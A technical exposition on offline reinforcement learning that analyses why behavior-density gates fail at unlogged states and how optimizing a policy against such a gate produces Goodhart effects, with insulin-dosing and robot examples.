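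Information from outside the log can show what the behavior policy would do in a state the log doesn't contain. For example, the same log of insulin doses could have come from a PID controller or from clinicians. The controller's formula gives the dose at a glucose level far above any in the log, but clinicians might have switched to an emergency protocol at that level.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, prove a related result for imitation learning, where a learner tries to match an expert's total reward using $N$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps each. For every learner, there is a problem with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states on which it falls short of the expert by at least a constant times $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$. In the problems behind this bound, each ordinary state has a single good action, which the learner can only guess if the state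 is missing from the recordings. Any other action sends it to a bad state where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The bound holds even if the learner can ask the expert what to do at the states it visits during $N$ episodes of its own.

*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) points out that an offline learner at an unvisited state lacks information about both which action the expert would have chosen and what each action does. A density estimator supplies a guess about only the expert's action. Even if that guess is right, the log contains no outcomes from that state.

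When states and actions are few enough to fit in a table, the designer has to choose explicitly what probabilities to assign at states absent from the log. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates each action's probability at a logged state as the fraction of visits on which that action occurred. At all other states, it gives each of the $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions a probability of $1/|\mathcal{A}|$. This uniform estimate is a sensible way to express ignorance but a poor basis for a gate. With five dose levels, each has a probability of 0.2 at an unlogged state, so a gate with a threshold of 0.05 accepts all of them.

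### Some action always passes a low threshold

The same problem occurs with continuous actions, and no choice of estimator avoids it entirely. Let the action space $A$ have volume $V$. At any state, the estimated density has to integrate to one over $A$. If every action had a density below $1/V$, then

$$\int_A \hat\pi_\beta(a|s)\,da < V\cdot\frac{1}{V} = 1$$

which is a contradiction. So at every state, at least one action has a density of at least $1/V$, and a gate with a threshold $\varepsilon$ below $1/V$ accepts that action. The proof does not use any property of the state. It holds for a patient unlike any in the log, and for a faulty sensor that reports negative glucose.

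A similar argument limits how often the gate can reject actions drawn from the model. At any state, the rejected actions have a density of at most $\varepsilon$ under the model and occupy a volume of at most $V$, so their total probability is at most $\varepsilon V$. An action drawn from the model therefore passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon V$.

This proof applies only to scores that are normalized over the allowed actions. A plain Gaussian can put most of its probability outside the allowed range, leaving every allowed action with a low density. The ELBO of a variational autoencoder and the prediction error of a diffusion model are not normalized densities, so the proof's conclusion may or may not hold for them. The proof also does not apply to a joint density over states and actions, because that density can be low for every action at an unfamiliar state. *Guardian-regularized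 Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* uses such a joint estimate to penalize unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions.

### Confident and uncertain estimates both pass

For example, a robot joint's command might take any value from −1 to 1, so that $V = 2$ and $1/V = 0.5$. At logged states, the estimator outputs a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, which matches the behavior policy. As in the dosing example, the threshold is the density two standard deviations from the mean, here about 0.27, so the gate accepts commands within 0.4 of the mean, or about 95% of logged behavior. Because 0.27 is less than 0.5, the gate must also accept some commands at every other state. The table shows which commands it accepts at an unlogged state for several estimator outputs, with the Gaussians centered at zero.

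| Estimate at the unlogged state | Highest density | Accepted commands | Share of the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian, deviation 0.05 | 7.98 | within 0.13 of the mean | 13% |
| Gaussian, deviation 0.2 | 1.99 | within 0.40 of the mean | 40% |
| Gaussian, deviation 0.5 | 0.80 | within 0.74 of the mean | 74% |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.50 | all | 100% |

In the first row, the estimated standard deviation is very small, even though the log has essentially no data to support the estimated mean. Commands near that mean therefore pass easily. The highest density is four times the highest density at a logged state, so by this measure the robot's most familiar command is at a state absent from the log.

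The uniform estimate in the last row much better reflects the log's lack of data about behavior at this state. But it gives every command a density of 0.5, so the gate accepts all of them. Representing uncertainty about behavior is therefore not enough by itself to make a gate reject commands. In this example, the gate accepts more commands as the estimator becomes less certain.

Raising the threshold above 0.5 would fix the last row. At 0.6, the gate refuses every command under the uniform estimate, but it also refuses about 12% of logged behavior instead of 5%. Under the collapsed estimate, it still accepts commands within 0.11 of the invented mean. As with the uniform insulin doses, it also refuses every command at logged states where the behavior policy chose commands uniformly. A conditional density can have the same value whether the behavior is varied or unknown, so a threshold can't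 separate the two cases.

The effect of a uniform estimate also depends on the number of action components. Suppose each component has a standard deviation of 0.2 at logged states and the designer again sets the threshold to accept 95% of logged behavior. With two components, the threshold is about 0.8 times the uniform density, so the gate still accepts every action under a uniform estimate. With three, the threshold is about 1.3 times the uniform density, and with six about 7.4 times, so the gate rejects every action. But even with six components, the gate would still accept the actions nearest the estimator's mean if the estimate only widened to a standard deviation of 0.5 in each component.

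A penalty of $-\lambda\log\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)$ has a similar weakness. If the estimate is uniform over actions, every action gets the same penalty, so the ranking of actions depends only on the estimated Q-values.

*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) rewards an agent with a multiple of $\log\big(q(a|s)/p(a|s)\big)$, where $q$ is a policy cloned from demonstrations and $p$ is uniform. The reward is designed to be positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions at demonstrated states, and zero for every action at all other states. This works for imitation because the positive rewards encourage the agent to return to the demonstrated states. But a support detector that used this score and treated zero as acceptable would accept every action at a state absent from the log.

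### Which way networks extrapolate

Whether an estimator collapses or becomes more uncertain at unlogged states is an empirical question, and the evidence points in both directions.

Collapse has a theoretical basis for classifiers, which would be the natural estimators if the designer divided doses into discrete levels. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. An input that moves far enough in a fixed direction eventually stays in one region, where each class's raw score changes at its own constant rate. In almost every direction, provided that no two classes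 have identical slopes, one class's score then exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, and its probability approaches 1. Such a dose classifier would therefore put nearly all its probability on a single dose level at a sufficiently extreme state.

The same reasoning applies to a cloned Gaussian whose ReLU network outputs $\log\sigma(s)$. Far from the data, $\log\sigma$ changes linearly with distance, so unless the code limits $\sigma$, it shrinks toward zero or grows without bound, depending on the direction. But the theorem requires unbounded inputs, and most sensors have a fixed range.

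Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks give every class nearly equal probability far from the training data. They regard this as the minimum a classifier should do, and propose training ReLU networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise images. This makes sense for a system that acts on confidence, but a gate with a threshold below $1/|\mathcal{A}|$ would then wrongly accept every dose instead of just one, because nearly equal probabilities would all exceed the threshold.

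Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite of collapse when they trained networks on eight image and text datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions tended toward a constant, which was often close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier, that best prediction is the overall frequency of each class. For a network that outputs a Gaussian, it is a wide Gaussian fitted to all the training labels, and the predicted variance rose as the inputs became less familiar. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants built into the network dominate its output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds.

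If a behavior estimator followed this pattern, it would output the overall distribution of logged actions at any state sufficiently unlike those in the log. It would then assign high probability to an action that was common in the log, even if the behavior policy took that action only in very different states.

In continuous control, Watson and colleagues report that the usual Gaussian policies have undefined behavior outside the data. The network's output typically keeps growing, and the tanh function squashes it to one end of the action range. For an insulin pump, that would be either no insulin or the maximum dose. Watson and colleagues modify the last layers of the network so that the policy approximately returns to a uniform distribution outside the data.

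### Variance collapse in cloned policies

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of collapse in behavior models. Its agent learns online, starting with expert demonstrations and then gathering its own experience in a simulator. A penalty proportional to the KL divergence keeps the agent's policy close to a reference policy $\pi_0$ fit to the demonstrations beforehand.

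In one task, the agent must open a door with a simulated five-fingered hand. The state consists of 39 numbers, the agent receives a reward only for success, and there are 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. When the reference policy was a cloned Gaussian, its predicted variance was small along the demonstrated trajectories and nearly zero away from them, where it kept falling during training. For a door position absent from the demonstrations, the cloned policy produced a confident but incorrect trajectory.

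Rudner and colleagues attribute the collapse to maximum likelihood, which encourages a network of limited size to use its capacity to fit the demonstrations. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues also trained their Gaussian networks by maximum likelihood, and the variance of those networks rose on unfamiliar inputs. The two sets of experiments differ in input type, architecture and amount of data, and neither shows which of these differences determines whether the variance rises or collapses.

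The collapse affects training through the gradient of the reference policy's log-density:

$$\nabla_a\log\pi_0(a|s) = -\frac{a-\mu_0(s)}{\sigma_0^2(s)}$$

This term pulls the agent's action toward the reference mean $\mu_0(s)$. For an action 0.4 away from the mean, the pull has size 10 when the standard deviation is 0.2 and 160 when it is 0.05. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient of the policy's loss grows without bound as the variance goes to zero. So the pull is strongest where the variance has collapsed, which is also where the mean is least reliable.

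To test this, they took a mean function that achieved 60% of optimal performance on simulated locomotion tasks and gave it constant variances of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the gradients grew sharply, and the agent learned more slowly or its returns collapsed. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

A second experiment, on the door task, isolated the effect of the variance. Every reference policy had the same mean function, which succeeded about 80% of the time on its own, and only the variance function differed. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles and networks that used dropout to estimate uncertainty, the trained agents reached success rates of at most 20% and then got worse. With variances from a Gaussian process, the success rate was nearly 100%. The agents trained with network variances did worse than the shared mean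 function alone, so a badly calibrated reference policy can leave an agent performing much worse than the policy's own mean.

### Floors, ensembles and the Gaussian process

Setting a minimum variance limits the size of the gradient, but it does not make the variance increase away from the demonstrations, so the penalty still pulls the agent toward poor means. The maximum-likelihood and ensemble policies in these experiments had this problem even though they already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1.

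Other repairs also fell short. Rewarding the reference policy for randomness during fitting reduced the collapse, but the variance was still high near the demonstrations and low elsewhere, except in isolated regions. Penalizing large weights did not correct the pattern either, and too strong a penalty made the network fit the demonstrated variance poorly. Replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, makes the gradient grow as $1/\sigma$ instead of $1/\sigma^2$. The Laplace version did slightly better than learning without demonstrations on one locomotion task, but the agent learned nothing useful on the door task.

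Ensembles did better in some settings. Disagreement between an ensemble's separately trained networks adds to its predicted variance, which collapsed in only some regions away from the demonstrations. On a simulated running robot with 15 demonstrations, ensembles and dropout networks were competitive with the Gaussian process. With a single demonstration, the Gaussian process performed as well as it had with 15, and its advantage over the other methods was larger.

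A Gaussian process predicts the action at a new state from the demonstrated actions at similar states. A function $k(s,s')$, known as the kernel, measures similarity. If $\bar S$ denotes the demonstrated states, the predicted variance is

$$\sigma^2(s) = k(s,s) - k(s,\bar S)\,k(\bar S,\bar S)^{-1}\,k(\bar S,s)$$

The first term is the variance before the model sees any data, and the second is the reduction from the demonstrations. With the kernels that Rudner and colleagues used, similarity falls toward zero with distance, so the reduction disappears far from the demonstrations and the variance returns to its original value. The increase in uncertainty is therefore built into the model and does not depend on how a network extrapolates.

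Fitting the process exactly with the standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of demonstrated steps, and each evaluation takes time proportional to the square of that number. The table shows the measured training time per epoch of 1,000 batches.

| Task and demonstrated steps | Neural network | Gaussian process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running robot, 1,000 | 12.0 s | 16.1 s |
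| Running robot, 5,000 | 11.6 s | 18.3 s |
| Running robot, 15,000 | 12.0 s | 46.5 s |
| Door opening, 5,000 | 19.6 s | 33.6 s |

Rudner and colleagues call the increase modest, which is fair for demonstration sets of this size, but offline logs are often much larger. Moving from 15,000 rows to the 100,000 in each patient's insulin log would multiply the quadratic part of the computation by about 44. However, they cite work that scales exact Gaussian processes to more than a million points.

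### What carries over to an offline gate

The variance collapse carries over most directly to a cloned-Gaussian gate, because Rudner and colleagues fitted their reference policy with the same model and loss, on fixed data, before any online learning. A large and varied log would cover more states than their 25 demonstrations of one task, so collapsed variances might affect a gate less often, but the experiments don't measure by how much.

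The gradient result only partly carries over. The penalty of Wu and colleagues contains the same log-density, so its gradient has the same form, but their method evaluates the penalty at logged states, where the fitted variance reflects real data. The gradient can still become very large if the logged behavior is nearly deterministic or if training also uses unlogged states. A hard threshold that only checks actions during deployment doesn't use a gradient.

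The success rates do not carry over to offline learning, because they depend on the agent's ability to practice. An online agent with a loose constraint at an unfamiliar state can try an action, see that it fails and learn from the result. High variance away from the demonstrations is useful to that agent because it allows exploration. An offline policy with the same loose constraint cannot correct its mistakes before deployment.

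This reverses the effect of the Gaussian process. If its standard deviation far from the data is 0.5, the gate in the robot-joint example accepts 74% of possible commands at an unlogged state, compared with 13% when the standard deviation collapsed to 0.05. The better-calibrated model therefore produces more false acceptances, and a policy optimized against an uncertain behavior model may also learn to exploit the wider range of accepted commands.

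The useful signal from the Gaussian process is the variance of its predicted mean, not the action's density. A designer could have the gate refuse whenever this variance is close to its prior value. This would check the state, as methods that estimate state density do. Lyapunov density models also check the state, and they consider the states an action leads to as well.

### How policies reach unlogged states

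Unlogged states matter because a policy can reach them, most commonly by drifting during deployment. Suppose a learned insulin policy always chooses doses near the top of the logged range. Each dose passes the gate, but the behavior policy never gave so many high doses in a row. After several hours, the patient may have a combination of glucose and active insulin that does not appear in the log. Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2025) argue in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that several methods that constrain actions, including the one by Wu and colleagues, concentrate on unfamiliar actions and neglect the unfamiliar states that a policy meets in use, where errors accumulate.

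Training can also produce unlogged states. Some offline methods fit a model of the environment to the log and use it to generate artificial experience. *Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models* (2021) describes a method that keeps the new policy close to a learned behavior model at the states the policy visits inside the learned environment. Some of those states may be far from any logged state, and some may be impossible in the real environment. The behavior model still returns a density for every action there, and its errors can affect training directly.

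A policy can also encounter states absent from the log when its starting conditions change. A hospital might use a policy for a new group of patients, or a robot might start from a position that its operators never tried. The first decision then depends on extrapolation, as with the unseen door position in the experiments by Rudner and colleagues. Even without a change, a finite log will miss some rare states, which is the source of the lower bound that Rajaraman and colleagues prove.

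### Why checks on the log miss the failure

Designers usually test an estimator by measuring its likelihood on held-out rows, which come from the same distribution of states as the training data. Two estimators that agree at those states get the same score, even if one collapses and the other becomes uniform everywhere else. The average penalty during policy training has the same limitation when it covers only logged states.

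*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) provides evidence that performance often depends on how a policy acts in states absent from the log. It trained policies offline on six navigation and manipulation tasks, then continued training them online. At each stage, it measured the error between the policy's actions and those of a pre-trained expert on three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy visited when it ran. In many of the tasks, the online training reduced only the error on visited states. That error was also the best predictor of performance.

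This experiment measured policy errors and did not test density gates. But a behavior model trained on the same states has the same gap, and held-out data would not reveal it either. The paper also found that offline learning generally improved when the expert's data contained more random variation, even though the individual actions were worse, because the data covered more states. More varied logs should also leave fewer unlogged states for a gate to evaluate.

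Watching the gate during deployment may not help either. In the robot-joint example, the gate accepts about 95% of logged commands. If the robot drifts to unlogged states where the estimator becomes uniform, the acceptance rate rises to 100%, so an engineer watching for refusals would see fewer of them as the states became less familiar. If the variance collapses instead, the gate accepts only commands close to the estimator's extrapolated mean, and the policy's commands are likely to be close if it was trained to imitate the estimator. To find these failures before deployment, the designer needs to test the gate at states the new policy reaches, using a simulator or a supervised trial, and to check separately whether the log contains similar states.

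## Why optimizing against the gate seeks out its errors

Even at states that the log covers well, a gate that misjudges very few actions can still let a policy choose an unsupported one. Engineers usually test an estimator on logged actions or random variations of them, but training moves the policy toward the actions with the highest estimated value among those that pass the gate. Some unsupported actions have a high estimated value only because the log contains no outcomes that would have lowered it. False acceptances that are rare among random actions can therefore be common among the policy's choices.

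### The measure, the target and the optimizer

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The effect is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In the simplest version of the paper's model, a regulator cannot observe the goal, so it permits every option whose proxy score is at least some threshold $c$.

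A density gate has the same form. The target is support, meaning that the log has enough evidence about an action to estimate its value. The measure is the estimator's score, $\log\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)$. The optimizer is the procedure that trains the policy, and optimization pressure is how hard it searches for actions that pass the gate and have high estimated value. The estimated value $\hat Q$ determines which of the permitted actions the policy takes, but it is also learned and has its own errors.

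Three of the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant describe apply here. The fourth, causal Goodhart, does not, because it concerns interventions that change how the proxy and the goal are connected, and training on a fixed log does not change the log.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. If a dose's true log-density is $e$ below the threshold and the estimator's error is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $e$, the dose passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, the estimator has overstated its log-density by $1.53e$ on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this figure for harmful changes to a language-model system that a noisy test wrongly accepts.

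Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to a region where the old relationship no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. The cloned Gaussian, for example, fits the common insulin protocol well but assigns a higher density to the gap between protocols than to the center of the second protocol. Another cause is a regime change, where the relationship really is different outside the observed range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to errors of interpolation and extremal Goodhart to errors of extrapolation, which are harder to anticipate because the behavior can change sharply.

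Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's. In one version, the regulator tries to align the agent by adding the proxy to the agent's objective, as a density penalty does. When the agent optimizes this objective, it produces extremal errors or makes regressional ones worse.

The word "adversarial" may suggest an intent to deceive the gate, which a policy network doesn't have. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post, notes that the adversarial category depends on agents, while the regressional and extremal ones are statistical. A co-author of the taxonomy replied that failures with several agents are all single-agent failures that result from misaligned goals or poor coordination. That reply fits this case well, because the policy's objective accounts for support only through the gate's score. If a supported action and a falsely accepted one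 have the same score, training favors whichever has the higher estimated value.

The post also argues that regressional Goodhart is not really Goodhart, because a noisy proxy can remain as informative at high values as it was before. A gate with only this kind of error would be biased at the threshold but still rank actions usefully. Extremal errors are more dangerous because they can make the ranking fail.

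### The argument and its premises

The argument that training will find the gate's errors has four premises:

1. The gate accepts some actions that the log does not support.
2. The Q-function overestimates some of these actions enough that they look better than the supported ones.
3. The policy's search can reach them.
4. Nothing corrects the gate while the policy trains.

If all four are true, increasing the optimization pressure makes an unsupported choice more likely.

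*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) assumes in its main error analysis that the error in the estimated log-density is at most $\epsilon_p$ at every state and action. With such a bound, a designer could prevent false acceptances by raising the log-density threshold by $\epsilon_p$, because every action that passed would have a true log-density above the original threshold. Ordinary training does not provide this bound. Suppose that all the logged insulin doses follow the common protocol, centered at 1.0, and that the estimator is perfect except that it moves 1% of its probability to a narrow interval between 3.99 and 4.01. The estimated density there is 0.5, which passes the earlier threshold of 0.27. The average log-likelihood of held-out doses falls by only 0.01, so a standard test would barely register the error.

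Errors of this kind occur in practice. In *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to logged actions and compared how two behavior models scored the perturbed actions. On two datasets from a simulated walking robot, a conditional variational autoencoder did not consistently give these actions low likelihoods, and the policies trained with it did noticeably worse than those trained with a Gaussian model. On most of the other seven datasets, the two models led to similar performance. Random noise is also a mild test, because it does not search for the estimator's errors. Better modeling might not remove all of them, because a properly uncertain imitator has to give some probability to actions that the demonstrator would never take, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL,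 But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*.

The premise about overestimation is less secure. A value network can also underestimate, and optimization won't steer the policy toward a falsely accepted dose with a low estimated value. But overestimation in a single region can be enough. If the gate has ten separate regions of false acceptance at a state, and the network is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one independently, the chance that it overestimates none of them is about 0.1%. The overestimate must also be large enough for the dose to score higher than the best supported one. Some offline methods lower the estimated values of actions outside the log, and where they succeed, the argument fails.

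A designer can also limit which actions the policy can reach. *ReFORM* (Zhang, So et al., 2026) trains a flow model to imitate the logged actions, then lets the policy choose only the noise that enters the flow, within fixed bounds. The policy can therefore produce only actions that the flow can generate, which may put a dose of 5 out of reach. However, the fitted flow's support can differ from the behavior policy's. For example, if the logged doses form two separate groups, a flow that starts from one connected region of noise also generates doses in the gap between them. Random noise may produce those doses very rarely, but a policy that controls the noise can select them every time.

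The last premise can still hold when a method adjusts the constraint during training. Han and colleagues raise the weight $\lambda$ on the density term when the average estimated log-density of the policy's actions is too low, and reduce it when the average is higher than necessary. They fit the behavior model beforehand and do not update it during this process. If the policy moves to actions that the model wrongly scores as familiar, the average rises and $\lambda$ falls, which loosens the constraint when it should tighten. Retraining the estimator on the same log would not add evidence, and treating every action the policy chooses as unsupported would also exclude its good choices.

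Operations researchers face the same difficulty when they use a learned model as a constraint in an optimization problem, such as a toxicity limit on a chemotherapy regimen. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2024) notes that the solution may satisfy the learned constraint but violate the true one. It calls the size of the violation the feasibility error. Measuring this error exactly requires evaluating the true function without noise, and *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) points out that no new evaluations are available when the data are fixed.

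The usual remedy in that field is a validity domain, a constraint added to keep the solution near the training data. A density gate serves as a validity domain for the Q-function. But unlike a simple box around the data, the gate is a learned model, so the optimizer can exploit the gate's errors as well as the Q-function's.

### Why the two models err in the same places

The density estimator and the Q-function learn from the same log, so both have to extrapolate where it has few examples of an action, and both tend to have large errors there. Suppose that 10% of candidate actions are in these poorly covered regions, and that the gate wrongly accepts 1% of them while the Q-function rates 10% of them above every supported action. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are independent within these regions and don't occur elsewhere. They then coincide for $10\% \times 1\% \times 10\% = 0.01\%$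 of all candidates. Over all candidates, the two error rates are 0.1% and 1%, so if the errors were unrelated, they would coincide for only 0.001%, a tenth as many.

The two networks can also err in the same direction. Suppose the log contains many large insulin doses at high glucose levels, mostly with good results, and none at moderate levels. Both networks might extend the pattern to moderate glucose, so that the density model overestimates how likely a large dose is there and the value network overestimates how well it works.

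Training reinforces the value errors by using the same data repeatedly. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) makes the simplifying assumption that the log causes a fixed error $\varepsilon_\beta(s,a)$ at each state and action, and shows that the estimated value of a policy then splits into two parts:

$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\varepsilon_\beta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

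The second part has the same form as a sum of rewards, so a policy that maximizes $\hat Q$ partly maximizes the errors. Each round of improvement can move the policy toward actions with larger positive errors, and these actions are more likely to be outside the support.

The paper tested this on a simulated running robot by comparing estimated values with the policies' actual returns. The Q-function used in training overestimated the returns. Q-functions trained from scratch on separately collected data did not have this bias, although their squared errors still tended to grow as the policy moved away from the logged behavior.

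This suggests training the gate and the Q-function on separate halves of the log. Their random errors would then be independent, so a few lucky outcomes in one half could not skew both models. But if the behavior policy never gave a dose of 5, neither half contains one, and both models still have to extrapolate to that dose.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates a related problem in policy evaluation. Splitting the data between the model that selects a policy and the model that evaluates it does not prevent exaggerated gains if both models share a systematic bias. One source of bias is regularization, which pulls estimates toward zero where data are scarce. In the insulin example, every reward is the negative of a risk score, so pulling a value toward zero makes a rarely tried dose look better. Two Q-functions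 trained on different halves of the log would probably share this error.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data constructed so that no policy could improve on random assignment. A standard model-based evaluation still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%.

Making the errors more independent requires information from elsewhere, such as a log from a different behavior policy, a physiological model or a clinician's dose limit. Another option is to evaluate the policy without a Q-function. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reweights outcomes that the optimizer has not seen so that they represent the new policy. The weights depend on the behavior policy's probabilities, so if that policy is unknown, the density estimator is needed again. Reweighting also can't evaluate a dose that never appears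 in the log.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Selecting the best of $N$ candidates shows how a small error rate grows. At one state, suppose that a generator proposes $N$ doses independently, and that each has a probability $p = 0.001$ of being a false acceptance whose estimated value exceeds that of every genuine candidate. The gate accepts at least one genuine candidate whenever a comparison is needed, and the policy takes the accepted dose with the highest estimated value. It therefore chooses a false one whenever at least one is present, with probability

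$$1-(1-p)^N$$

This is 0.1% for one candidate, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The insulin controller makes a decision every three minutes, or 480 times a day, so a rate of 9.5% would mean about 46 unsupported doses a day.

Most of this growth comes from the assumption that false candidates always look better. The table compares this assumption with two weaker ones, keeping the proportion of false acceptances at 0.1%. In the middle column, the estimated values of genuine and false candidates are Gaussian with the same mean, but the standard deviation is twice as large for false candidates. In the last column, the two distributions are identical.

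| Candidates | False ones always look better | False ones vary twice as much | No difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 5% | 0.1% |

In the last column, searching harder does not increase the rate. A search finds the gate's errors only if those errors are associated with high estimated values. The middle column shows that unsupported actions will be overrepresented among the highest estimates if the Q-function's estimates are less reliable for them, even if those estimates are no higher on average.

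The shape of the error distribution also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the discrepancy between a measure and its goal determines whether over-optimizing the measure is useless or harmful. Goodhart effects are more likely when the tail is long, so rare but very large overestimates, as in the column where false candidates always look better, are worse for a gate than frequent small ones.

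The value of $p$ depends on both the gate and the source of the candidates. In the island example, the behavior policy would almost never propose a dose near 4.0. The fitted model proposes one 1% of the time, and a generator that samples uniformly from 0 to 5 does so 0.4% of the time. If the island looks better than every supported dose, choosing the best of 100 samples from the fitted model picks a dose from the island 63% of the time. The gate is the same for all three generators, so a false-acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the candidates were generated.

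### Sampling, gradients, thresholds and penalties

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways to enforce a support constraint. One of them, sampling from a behavior model, limits optimization pressure. The probability that the best of $N$ candidates comes from a region is at most $N$ times the region's probability under the model. If the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing an action from a region, the best of 1,000 draws has at most a one-in-a-million chance of coming from there.

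Gradient-based training has no such limit. The policy network follows the slope of the objective, so it can reach a region that random sampling would almost never find, especially when actions have many components. But the slope has to lead there. If the estimated density is very low between 1.4 and 3.99, a density penalty creates a barrier between the common protocol and the island at 4.0. A policy that starts near 1.0 may never cross it, while sampling from the fitted model can easily produce a dose on the island. Gradient search is therefore more likely to find false acceptances connected to the logged actions by a path of acceptable scores. The barrier can still fail, because the policy uses the same network weights at every state, so an update at one state can shift its dose at another.

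A hard threshold and a penalty also respond differently to errors. Compare a supported action $g$, for which both estimates are correct, with an unsupported action $u$. Let $e_Q$ be the amount by which the Q-function overestimates $u$, and $e_D$ the amount by which the estimator overstates its log-density. With a penalty, the policy prefers $u$ if

$$e_Q + \lambda e_D > \big[Q(g)-Q(u)\big] + \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\beta(g|s)}{\pi_\beta(u|s)}$$

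The two errors add, so a large enough error in either model can make the policy prefer $u$. Suppose that the actions have equal true values, that $g$ has 10,000 times the density of $u$, and that $\lambda = 0.5$. The right-hand side is then 4.6. If the Q-function overestimates $u$ by 5, the policy prefers $u$ even when the density estimate is perfect. If the overestimate is only 2.5, the estimator must also overstate the density of $u$ by a factor of about 67 or more.

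A hard threshold fails only when both errors occur at once, because no overestimate of value can get a rejected action through the gate. This is an advantage, but the threshold offers no further protection against an action that passes. The nearly step-shaped penalty that Gao and colleagues use falls in between. The penalty is $\lambda$ for leaving the estimated support and barely increases farther out. Once an overestimate exceeds $\lambda$, the policy can choose a very remote action as easily as one just outside the boundary.

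### Four failures that look alike

When a policy trained with a density gate performs badly, a fooled estimator is only one possible cause.

| Failure | Score of the chosen action | Evidence in the log | Direct remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fooled estimator | High and wrong | Little or none | Better estimator or weaker search |
| Outbid penalty | Low and correct | Little or none | Larger $\lambda$ or a hard limit |
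| Loose threshold | Correct, slightly above the threshold | Too little | Higher threshold |
| Value error inside the support | High and correct | Many nearby actions | Better value estimates |

Optimizing a policy against the density score produces a Goodhart effect on that score only when the policy finds unsupported actions to which the model wrongly assigns high density. A policy can also choose an unsupported action because its estimated value outweighs the density penalty, but in that case the score still tracks support.

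An experiment by Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, illustrates the outbid penalty. They used TD3+BC, which penalizes the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged action and has no density estimator. They varied the weight on estimated value across nine simulated locomotion tasks, using a standard score on which a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The average score was 66.6 for the lowest range of weights, 41.9 for the middle range and 19.3 for the highest. Some of the decline may come from worse value estimates, because the policy in TD3+BC also supplies the actions for the Q-function's training targets. Even so, a similar decline in a method that does use a density estimator would not by itself show that the estimator was wrong.

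A loose threshold can produce the same symptoms. Kang and colleagues constrained a one-legged robot's planner with learned density-based scores and varied the threshold. With a low threshold, the planner exploited errors in its model of the robot's movement, and the robot fell over. With a high one, the robot stood still, which kept it close to the data but did not complete the task. Because they used falls as a stand-in for leaving the data distribution, these results do not separate falls caused by a low threshold from falls caused by errors in the scores.

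Value errors inside the support can occur even when the gate makes no mistakes. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* describes a grid of states in which one good state always gives a reward of 1 and many bad states give random rewards with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. A single logged reward from a bad state has about a 7% chance of exceeding 1. With enough bad states logged only once, some will probably look better than the good one, and a policy that goes to them takes only actions that appear in the log. More visits to each state would reduce the error, but a stricter density threshold might not.

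If the policy moves away from the data because an action's estimated value outweighs the penalty, the estimator's scores for the policy's actions will fall, and an engineer can detect this by tracking them during training. If the estimator instead mistakenly gives high scores to unsupported actions, the scores stay high while the policy moves away from the data. Detecting that requires a check that does not rely on the estimator, such as counting the logged examples near each chosen state and action.

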